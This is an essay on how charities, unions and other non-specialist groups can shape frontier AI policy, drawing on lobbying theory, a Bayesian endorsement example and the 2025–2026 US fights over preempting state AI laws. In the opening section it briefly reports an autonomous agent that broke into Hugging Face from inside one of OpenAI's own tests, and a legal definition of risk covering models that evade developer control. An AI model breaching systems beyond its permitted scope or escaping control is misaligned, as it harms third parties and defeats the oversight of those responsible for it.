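# How civil society groups without AI programmes can influence frontier AI policy

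## Who these groups are and where frontier AI policy is made

Frontier AI policy consists of the laws, regulations and voluntary commitments that govern the most capable AI models. Governments, AI companies and organisations founded to study AI do most of the work on it. Groups with other missions, such as children's charities, trade unions, consumer bodies, veterans' associations and faith groups, also sign open letters about AI, brief ministers and give evidence to legislatures, often without anyone on staff who works on the subject. It is unclear whether these groups change what governments and companies do or mostly add their names to decisions that would have been the same without them.

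### What frontier AI means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer, whereas a spam filter does only one. The frontier moves as models improve, so *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, ties the term to what "today's most advanced models" can do. It also includes some narrower systems that could cause similar harm.

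Lawmakers need a measurable way to decide which models to regulate, and most have chosen the amount of computing used to train them. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold. The EU presumes that a model trained with 10^25 operations or more poses "systemic risk", but a developer can rebut the presumption.

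Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for these numbers. The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 US executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed this threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Policymakers will have to change it, which is one of the decisions outside groups can try to influence.

Governments treat these models separately from everyday uses of AI because of the scale of harm they could cause. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with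 no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Some of this has already affected how companies behave. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

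Reach also matters under European law, because the EU AI Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". One model can underlie thousands of products, so a flaw in the model appears in all of them.

Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data mostly fall under other laws, which govern how people use a system rather than how a company builds it. Maldonado wants to keep rules on use separate from rules on development. This is awkward for a disability charity or a tenants' union, since most of what it knows concerns use. But the boundary is not firm. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act counts the spread of illegal and discriminatory content among the systemic risks of general-purpose models, while the EU's code of practice, by Maldonado's account, narrows the list to weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Whether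 a charity's subject counts as a frontier issue can therefore depend on which text an official uses.

### Three kinds of group

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations sent the US Senate a joint letter about frontier AI, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories include all three kinds of group relevant here.

A **specialist AI group** is an organisation founded to work on AI policy or AI safety, such as the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

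A **domain group with AI staff** has a mission other than AI but employs people to work on it. Examples include Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, and Consumer Reports, which tests products.

A **non-specialist group** has a mission other than AI and no standing AI programme. Common Cause, which campaigns on voting and government ethics, and the veterans' organisation Common Defense come closest among the signatories. Sorting groups by mission is rough, because a list of signatures does not show whom each group employs, and a group can change category by hiring one person.

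The distinction matters because many of the well-known cases, especially on child protection, involve domain groups with AI staff. There is less evidence about groups with no AI work, and a success by a charity with its own technical analysts is weak evidence of what a charity without them could do. Non-specialist groups are also the norm. In a survey in CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, only 17% of respondents said their organisations try to influence how AI is developed, deployed or regulated.

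### Where the decisions are made

| Place | What it decides |
|---|---|
| US Congress | Federal statutes, including whether federal law displaces state law; hearings and subpoenas |
| US executive branch | Executive orders, agency rules, agreements with companies |
| US states | Statutes that bind developers; enforcement by state officials |
| UK Parliament and departments | Parliament passes and amends Acts; departments draft bills and regulations, and run the AI Security Institute, which tests models |
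| EU institutions | The Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council amend and adopt them; the AI Office, inside the Commission, supervises general-purpose models |
| United Nations | Resolutions, expert panels and intergovernmental dialogue, none of which directly binds a company |
| AI companies | When to release a model, how to test it, what it will refuse to do |

Congress is the busiest of these places in the United States, but it has so far produced the least law. At the start of December 2026 it was considering three serious frontier AI bills and had passed none. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but that they differ a good deal in strength. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE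 AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

A bill also has to get through committees, so an outside group needs to know which committee is handling the clause it cares about. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026, covered subjects from teacher training to cybersecurity and would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its sponsors split it up for that reason. By mid-September, none of the pieces had reached the House floor.

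The executive branch has moved faster, mainly by agreement with the companies. On 3 December 2026, a White House task force and six firms (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on dates for safety commitments. Each firm is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

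States can make voluntary safety practices mandatory. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

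Regulators keep making decisions after a law passes. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, but the Commission can still amend the computing threshold without a new statute. Under the Act's preamble, civil society should have a say on thresholds, alongside scientists and industry. This work is slow and technical, few people follow it, and a group that stops paying attention after the final vote will miss it.

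At the UN, governments have set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A group that goes there is trying to shape what governments later do at home.

### Three routes

A **public statement** is an open letter, joint declaration or endorsement addressed to policymakers or the public. In the September letter, a typical example, the signatories asked the Senate for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states can exceed. Signing such a letter takes a non-specialist group very little work, since someone else has usually written it.

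A **policy relationship** is repeated working contact with legislators, officials or regulators. California's SB 53 gives groups an opportunity to build one. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, taking account of "input from stakeholders". The law names academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies as stakeholders. It does not name charities or unions, but its wording does not exclude them. A consumer body could build a policy relationship by sending in comments every year and meeting the same officials in between.

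**Targeted expertise** is evidence or drafting on a narrow point where a group knows more than the policymaker. The European AI & Society Fund's *Closing the expertise gap* gives the example of civil society researchers who documented nudified images of women and children on Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The fund credits their work with leading regulators to act. It pays for this kind of work, so it has a stake in the claim, but the researchers did collect evidence that a regulator could use.

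Groups combine the routes. A signature may lead to a meeting, and a useful fact brought to that meeting may lead to another.

### How to tell whether a group made a difference

Influence means a change in a policy that would not have happened, or would have happened later or in a weaker form, without the group. Groups often report something less, such as access (a meeting with a minister) or a change of text (a sentence in a bill that may never pass). An effect is a change in what companies or officials do. The September signatories wanted audits to be mandatory and independent. In December six companies agreed to hire external auditors, but voluntarily, which meets the demand only in part. Their agreement will have had an effect if an auditor finds a problem and a company fixes it or holds back a model.

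A government may meet a group's demand in full without having been influenced by the group. For example, an association of rural pharmacists might write to a health ministry in March, asking that AI companies report within three days any incident in which a model has helped someone make a poison. If the ministry issued a rule with a three-day deadline in November, the association could tell its members that it had won, even if its letter had no effect.

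The pharmacists got the deadline they asked for, but they may not have influenced the decision. Officials had already copied that deadline from a cybersecurity rule in January. A poisoning case was widely reported in June, and a new government took office in September promising stricter rules. The national police federation had also been pressing for the same deadline all year.

Now suppose that the January draft gave companies fifteen days. An official's note of an April meeting records that the pharmacists argued this was too long, because hospitals need to know which antidotes to stock, and the next draft gives companies three days. The claim is now much stronger, because the text changed after the meeting, on the point the pharmacists raised and for the reason they gave.

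That story includes all the usual rival explanations, which are a scandal, an election, a stronger ally and a decision already taken. Real cases have just as many possible causes. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in several areas. The September signatories asked for the opposite, a federal minimum that left stronger state laws in place. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the Act's sponsors, published an outline that did what they had asked.

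The letter may have helped, but the order of events cannot show whether it did, because much else had happened by then. The Hugging Face breach had prompted a series of new bills. Four days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive had published an essay urging slower development of AI, and the heads of rival companies agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The November midterms then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ted Lieu, who was soon to join the House Democratic leadership, had said that he would reject any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling.

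*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes the three main ways political scientists measure influence, and their shortcomings. One is process-tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step from drafts, minutes and interviews. It comes closest to showing cause, but it is laborious and can miss a private phone call. Another is to ask the people involved who mattered. This measures "attributed influence" and relies on their memories, which may exaggerate their own role.

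The remaining method, preference attainment, compares what each group wanted with what the final policy contains. It works for hundreds of groups at once, but it would count the pharmacists as winners in both versions of their story. Most such studies also look only at groups that lobbied, so they can't show how much of their success those groups would have had anyway. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems, includes organisations that lobby very little or not at all.

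## Why policymakers might listen to a group that knows little about AI

Political scientists have proposed several reasons why policymakers might give their time to a group with no AI staff, such as a children's charity, even though it cannot tell them how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Which reason is right matters because each would leave different evidence in meeting records, drafts and votes.

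### Information in exchange for access

One explanation treats lobbying as a trade. Officials and politicians need information that they cannot produce themselves, and they give access to whoever can supply it. Bouwen (2002), in *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament*, calls this information "access goods" and distinguishes three kinds:

- Expert knowledge is the technical know-how that officials need to write a workable rule.
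- Information about the "European encompassing interest" covers what a whole sector needs across the EU.
- Information about the "domestic encompassing interest" covers what the sector needs in one country.

An interest is more encompassing when more of the affected parties helped to define it. A federation that has consulted its members can therefore give policymakers information about an encompassing interest, which a single firm mostly can't do.

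The EU institutions want different information from outside groups because they do different jobs. The Commission drafts proposals and has too few staff, so it most wants expert knowledge. The Parliament assesses those proposals from a European point of view, so it wants to know about the European interest. The Council, where national governments bargain, most wants information about the domestic interest. The Commission settles most of the technical detail before a proposal reaches the Parliament and the Council, so they need less expertise.

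This predicts that a children's charity will get little access while Commission officials decide how much computing power should trigger a duty, and more once members of the Parliament ask how the proposal would affect families. Bouwen also links access goods to legitimacy. Politicians can defend a law more easily if they can show that they heard from the people it affects, and a charity can help with that even if it has nothing to say about how models work. A European federation should do better in the Parliament than a single national charity, but it will be slower because each layer of consultation takes time.

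Bouwen developed and tested the theory with 126 interviews about financial services, so applying it to charities is an extrapolation. He uses "expert knowledge" to mean knowledge of a market. A charity that runs a helpline knows other things that officials can't easily find out, such as how offenders approach children, and this may gain it access earlier than the theory suggests. Bouwen also notes that access is necessary for influence but is not the same thing.

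### Help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if they are trying to change minds or buy votes. The sums also seem too small for vote-buying. By one estimate, farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill with extra campaign contributions of only $180. Vote-buying doesn't explain why legislators invite evidence from public interest groups that have no money to give and few members to mobilise, either.

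*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) treats lobbying as a subsidy to legislators. To influence policy, legislators have to draft amendments, negotiate and build support, but they care about many issues and have too little staff time for any of them. Lobbyists specialise, so they can give a sympathetic office the research, draft text and political intelligence it lacks. This help lets the office get more done without changing the legislator's opinions.

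The form of the help matters. Suppose a legislator's office has 100 staff hours a month and spends 20 of them on AI and children. A charity sends a finished speech that saves the office ten hours. If the office keeps its priorities, it will spend only two of those hours on AI and children and the other eight on issues such as hospitals and farm prices. The charity would do better to offer an hour of its caseworker's time for every hour the office spends on AI and children. The office's 20 hours would then yield 40 hours of work on the subject, even if the office put in no extra time. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this kind of matching grant, because only a legislator can introduce an amendment, and someone in the office has to work on it.

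On this theory, a children's charity can get access to legislators without offering votes or money. Its help lets those who already care about child protection do more, but hardly sways opponents or waverers. The best ally is someone with power over the timetable, such as a committee chair, who can achieve more with the same help.

Two things may limit this for frontier AI. A charity with one policy officer has little staff time to offer, and a legislator who is its ally on child protection may not support it on AI. For example, a legislator can want fake nude images banned and still oppose any duty on the developers of large models.

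### The right moment and the right venue

An ally can use help only when there is something to work on. John Kingdon's theory of agenda-setting, first published in 1984, explains when that happens. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes the theory's three "streams", which run through politics more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts work out solutions. The politics stream includes elections, changes in public mood and pressure from interest groups. An issue reaches the agenda when the streams meet during a short "policy window", often with the help of a "policy entrepreneur" who has been waiting for the chance.

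A group that knows little about AI can still work in the problem stream. Signé describes later research by Knaggård on "problem brokers", who get others to see a matter as a public problem but don't have to propose a solution themselves. A children's charity could do this with cases from its helpline and leave a specialist AI group to draft a bill.

Scandals sometimes create an opportunity to influence policy. Birkland, whose research Signé also reviews, found that the effect of a crisis depends on existing public interest, on how clear the causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to act. So a scandal that seems to explain a charity's success might have changed nothing if the charity had not been prepared.

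An issue that reaches the agenda may still not lead to a new law. Adoption depends on bargaining between parties and on who can block a bill, and a charity that helped draw attention to the problem may have little to offer at that stage.

In a 2024 study that Signé summarises, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media led to more attention from Congress when the discussion was about economics but not when it was about ethics. This is more encouraging for a union that warns about jobs than for a faith group that warns about human dignity. It is unclear whether child safety belongs with economics or ethics.

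Kingdon's theory is flexible enough to fit almost any success after the fact. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) complains that most scholars apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. The theory becomes more useful if researchers define an open policy window in advance, for instance as a sudden change in a social indicator, a feasible and affordable solution, and weak organised opposition.

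Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy often stays the same for years because a small set of insiders controls both how people understand an issue and who gets to decide it. Outsiders can break this "policy monopoly" by taking the issue to another institution, a tactic political scientists call venue shopping. If a technology ministry treats AI as a matter for engineers, a children's charity might do better with a committee on families or a state attorney general, where its knowledge counts for more.

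Groups do not always choose venues shrewdly. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied Canadian forest campaigners and concluded that groups can choose venues experimentally, and that they also pick venues to suit their own needs and identity. A charity may go to the UN because its parent organisation has always worked there, so its presence is weak evidence that the UN is a good place to change AI policy.

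### Showing that the public cares

"Outside lobbying" means appealing to the public to put pressure on policymakers. For *Outside Lobbying* (1998), Kollman interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers in Washington and compared the groups' positions with opinion polls. He found that leaders mostly go public when they believe their position is already popular, whereas many political scientists used to think that groups did so mainly to recruit members. Legislators who might have ignored an issue then learn from the campaign that voters care about it.

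On this account, a children's charity should get results from a public campaign only when parents are already worried about AI. But a campaign can also create the concern it is supposed to reveal, and a legislator may not be able to tell the difference. Ten thousand phone calls from parents are at least hard to arrange, but an open letter is easy to sign, so it is unclear what, if anything, a legislator should conclude from a signature.

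### What an endorsement is worth

The following example uses invented numbers. A legislator initially thinks an AI bill has a 0.5 probability of being good. A specialist AI group supports most AI bills, endorsing good ones with probability 0.95 and bad ones with probability 0.80. A children's charity rarely says anything about AI, and endorses good bills with probability 0.30 and bad ones with probability 0.05.

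Bayes' rule gives the belief that the legislator should hold after an endorsement:

belief = (0.5 × chance of endorsing a good bill) ÷ (0.5 × chance of endorsing a good bill + 0.5 × chance of endorsing a bad bill)

The probability that a bill is good, given a group's endorsement, is 0.475 ÷ 0.875, or 0.54, for the specialist group and 0.15 ÷ 0.175, or 0.86, for the charity. The charity's endorsement is much stronger evidence that a bill is good, even though the charity knows less about AI, because it is six times as likely to endorse a good bill as a bad one. The specialist group is only about 1.2 times as likely to do so.

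The specialist group's silence is more informative than the charity's. If the specialist group declines to endorse a bill, a policymaker's belief that the bill is good falls to 0.20, because the group would almost certainly have supported a good one. The charity's silence lowers that belief only to 0.42, since the charity usually stays silent anyway.

The charity can easily waste this advantage. The table shows what happens if it changes its habits.

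| Who endorses the bill | Chance of endorsing a good bill | Chance of endorsing a bad bill | Belief after the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI group | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Charity that rarely speaks | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Charity that signs half of all requests unread and judges the rest as before | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| Charity that signs everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the charity signs half of the requests unread, a legislator learns only about as much from its signature as from the specialist group's, and if it signs everything, the legislator learns nothing.

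Long lists of signatories raise a similar problem. If two charities like the one above judged the bill independently and both endorsed it, the legislator's belief would rise to 0.97. With three it would pass 0.99, and fifty would leave no real doubt. But if the specialist group recruited all fifty, and they signed because they trust it, their signatures reflect only that group's judgement, and the legislator's belief should rise only to 0.54.

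The number of groups that declined to sign also matters, though open letters do not normally list them. If the organiser had asked 1,000 charities, and each had judged the bill independently with the probabilities above, a good bill would have attracted about 300 signatures and a bad one about 50. A letter with 50 names would then be strong evidence that the bill was bad.

Real people seem to reason somewhat like this. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that newspaper endorsements shifted American voters, but that a left-leaning paper's support for a Democrat had less effect than support from a neutral or right-leaning paper, because readers discounted predictable endorsements. According to Nieman Lab, they estimated only a 10% chance that The New York Times would endorse George W. Bush in 2000, so its endorsement of Al Gore had minimal impact. Manzi and Hall,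 in *Friends You Can Trust*, similarly argue that US Supreme Court justices read a group's brief in light of its ideological reputation.

Neither case involves a legislator deciding on a technical bill. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) comes closer, examining the letters in which members of Congress ask colleagues to support a bill. It found that endorsements from well-connected groups helped to attract cosponsors, especially early on, when members had little information. However, a charity that rarely deals with AI may not be well connected among the people who do.

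### Objections

The example assumes that the charity can tell a good AI bill from a bad one, which is the assumption most in doubt. If the charity endorses 5% of good bills and 5% of bad ones, its support is rare but gives policymakers no information about whether a bill is good. If it can judge a little, and endorses 10% of good bills and 5% of bad ones, its endorsement raises a policymaker's belief that the bill is good to 0.67.

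The best reply is that a charity doesn't have to judge a whole bill. It may know whether a duty to report abuse images would help the police find a child, but not where to set a computing threshold. A legislator can trust it on the first question and ignore it on the second, particularly if the charity says which parts of the bill it understands. This argument supports advising on specific clauses more than it supports signing open letters, which usually means endorsing the whole package.

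Legislators may also suspect that a group speaking outside its field is showing loyalty to a party. *Politicizing Pluralism*, a study of several decades of interest group positions on bills in Congress, found that groups whose core issue had become politicised were more likely to take positions outside it, and that they did so to show their party alignment. In the Niskanen Center's *Counterproductive Interest Group Polarization*, researchers discussing a book on the subject call this "mission creep" and date the rise of this partisan sorting to about the 1990s. A legislator can learn about the group's politics from such an endorsement, but little about the bill. Legislators are less likely to suspect a children's charity with supporters in both parties than a union or an environmental group, but the charity would lose that advantage if it always signed with the same partners.

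The charity also risks lending its name to someone else's agenda. Signé notes that policy entrepreneurs sometimes build a broad coalition to spread a message while a small closed group works out the proposal. A charity could easily join the coalition without having any say in the proposal.

But small organisations often need partners. *Strange Bedfellows*, a book about advocates for the poor before the US welfare reform of 1996, argues that groups with few resources gained influence by working with diverse allies, because they could pool their resources. Signing a partner's text seems fair if the charity can change it first, or at least add a clause of its own. If it can do neither, it gets very little in return for the use of its reputation.

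A group that knows little about AI might also crowd out better-informed voices. Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that this risk is real, because when a legislator tells an assistant to work on a lobbyist's idea, some other task goes undone. AI policy gets more attention overall if the lost task is on an unrelated subject, but the public may be worse off if it is a meeting with an engineer who has found a flaw in a bill's testing rules.

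The seriousness of this objection probably depends on timing. Officials need technical advice most while they are drafting, so a charity with only a general concern would do less harm by waiting until the legislature considers amendments. It could also bring an engineer to the meeting. The objection does not apply to a charity with evidence that nobody else has, because nobody is better informed on that point.

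### Predictions that the evidence can test

The theories are compatible in places, but they lead to different expectations about what a charity's work should change:

- If lobbying is a subsidy, contact with a charity will lead sympathetic legislators to do more, such as tabling amendments or asking questions, and few others will change their position. If endorsements work as signals, undecided legislators should move too, mostly early in a bill's life. Field experiments on contacting legislators can help to separate these.
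- If policymakers value a charity for what it knows, the changes it wins should be in clauses about its own subject. Rules on computing thresholds or model audits should look much the same with or without it.
- If legislators reason as in the worked example, a few unexpected signatories who decided independently should count for more than a long list that one organiser put together. Statistical studies of coalitions can check whether breadth matters more than size.
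- If timing matters most, the same request should fail before a scandal and succeed after it. To credit the charity as well, one would need a similar scandal in which no group was ready and nothing changed.
- If venues matter, a group that failed in one institution should do better after moving the same demand to another where its subject carries more weight.

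## Case evidence from the US Congress: the fight over state AI laws

Members of Congress have tried three times since 2025 to limit what US states can do about AI. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal rule stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. The first attempt, a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill, failed. The second, in the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The third began with a draft bill in June 2026 and is still going on. Children's groups, unions and consumer bodies campaigned against the first and third, and enough of the bargaining was public to compare their objections with what happened to the text.

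### The moratorium of 2025

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025. AI companies wanted a single set of rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz it was hard to imagine how his company could comply with 50 different sets, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Supporters also argued that differing state laws would hold American firms back in competition with China. The House included a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts.

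The Senate could not copy the House text because the package was moving under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of such packages. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which states would have to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to remain eligible for additional funds from BEAD, the federal broadband programme. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

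The condition gave opponents a second argument. The bill set aside $500 million for AI deployment, but groups warned that states which regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme. Axios reports that this brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian, and that tying the condition to broadband money backfired. A group could make this argument without knowing how an AI model works, as long as it understood the funding clause.

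By late June the opposition included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the governors' letter. Labour unions, faith-based organisations and more than 100 consumer and children's groups also asked Congress to remove the provision. So did parents whose children had died because of online harms. One of them, Megan Garcia, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that a moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

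The outcome then changed within four days:

- On the weekend of 28 and 29 June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican opponent of the ban. It cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent.
- Groups attacked the wording of the exemptions, and Blackburn backed out. On the night of Monday 30 June, she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, introduced an amendment to strike the entire provision.
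- After 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, the Senate passed that amendment by 99 votes to 1. Cruz withdrew the compromise and voted with the majority. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against.

Critics objected that the exemptions came with a condition, under which states could still have lost the power to enforce an AI rule if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Most child-safety rules put some burden on a chatbot company, since it has to check ages or change what the chatbot will say. A company could have gone to court and argued that the burden was too great. Groups warned that Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists this way.

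### Who defeated the moratorium

The 99 to 1 vote makes the contest look more one-sided than it was. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. Jim Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, also thought that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked like it might survive. Once the deal collapsed, senators had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose. Explaining who influenced the outcome therefore mostly means explaining why Blackburn changed her mind over a couple of days.

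According to a later Axios article, Blackburn's main motives were her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for federal legislation on children's online safety. She also had to consider Nashville's country music industry, an important local industry that had championed the ELVIS Act. She would probably have opposed a plain ten-year ban even if no charity had written to her. But she already had these commitments when she accepted the compromise, so they can't fully explain why she dropped it. She said afterwards that there were "problems with the language", which is what the groups had been saying.

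That is the best evidence of influence in this case, because the change followed the objection and matched it. It isn't conclusive, since her own staff could have found the same flaw and others were pressing her party at the same time. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, two influential right-wing populists, had called the ban a giveaway to technology companies.

Opposition from governors is the strongest rival explanation for why so many Republicans turned against the ban. The governors stood to lose legal powers and broadband money, and a Republican senator cannot easily ignore a Republican governor at home. Cruz had strengthened their case by tying the ban to that money. Pressure from the White House was also uneven. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, publicly supported the ban, but Trump made no specific public statement about it, although Cruz claimed that Trump had privately called the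 compromise "a terrific agreement".

Cruz blamed "outside interests", among which he included a teachers' union leader, transgender groups, left-wing groups, China and the governor of California. His account may be useful because he had nothing to gain by flattering a union. But he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him, and blaming the left was more convenient for him than blaming his own party.

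It is harder to say what faith groups and conservative family groups contributed. Axios includes faith-based organisations in its list of opponents but doesn't credit them with any particular step. Their opposition may have made it easier for a Republican to defy a Republican committee chair. This would fit the theory that unexpected endorsements carry more information, but neither Axios nor Brown and O'Brien quote a senator who gave it as a reason.

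The groups probably deserve some credit for the collapse of the compromise, but I don't think the vote proves that a long list of groups can stop a bill. The groups criticised a clause about children, and the senator who acted on the criticism already cared about children. Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory predicts this kind of success, in which a group helps an ally do more without having to convert an opponent.

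The win also had a downside for child-safety groups. Blackburn was the lead Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, and the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that her withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for it. Hoefer lobbies on AI, but other Axios sources also expected the episode to complicate the bill's passage.

### The executive order of December 2025

The administration next tried to limit state laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to part of their broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Senate had rejected a similar funding threat five months earlier.

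The order made an exception for child safety only in its section on future legislation, which directed officials drafting a recommendation to Congress not to propose preempting state child-safety laws. The exception did not cover the task force's lawsuits or the funding condition. A children's charity could therefore cite it as a promise about a future bill, but states could not use it to protect existing laws.

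State laws could also be weakened without preemption. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it removed many of the safety and testing requirements. The pressure on Colorado came through the courts, so the groups that won in the Senate had no similar vote to win.

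### How the June draft became the FRONTIER Act

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. In return, it would have imposed federal safety duties on the largest developers.

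The new text was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier text covered state rules that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The new text applied only to laws "specifically" about model development.

Many groups opposed the draft anyway. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, said it was unacceptable to "tie the hands of states" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

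Later that month Demand Progress, a progressive campaigning organisation, sent congressional leaders a letter from more than 130 groups asking them to reject the bill. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* names the service workers' union SEIU, the Center for Biological Diversity, Common Cause and the Consumer Federation of America among the signatories. The groups argued that only states were enforcing protections for the public from AI, and that the few regulatory laws states had passed were designed not to conflict.

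Some of the campaign's claims went beyond the draft bill's text. A Demand Progress adviser warned that the bill would stop state laws against pornographic deepfakes and chatbots that flirt with children. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would have preserved state laws on child sexual abuse material, consumer privacy and civil rights, as well as rules on AI products after deployment.

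But a court might have struggled to separate development from deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

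On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft came out, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office describes it in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* as an updated version of the parts of the June draft that concerned the Commerce Department. The 130 groups had therefore been attacking an earlier version of the same frontier-safety rules, and comparing the two versions shows what the sponsors changed.

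| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protection against retaliation | No route for reporting violations |

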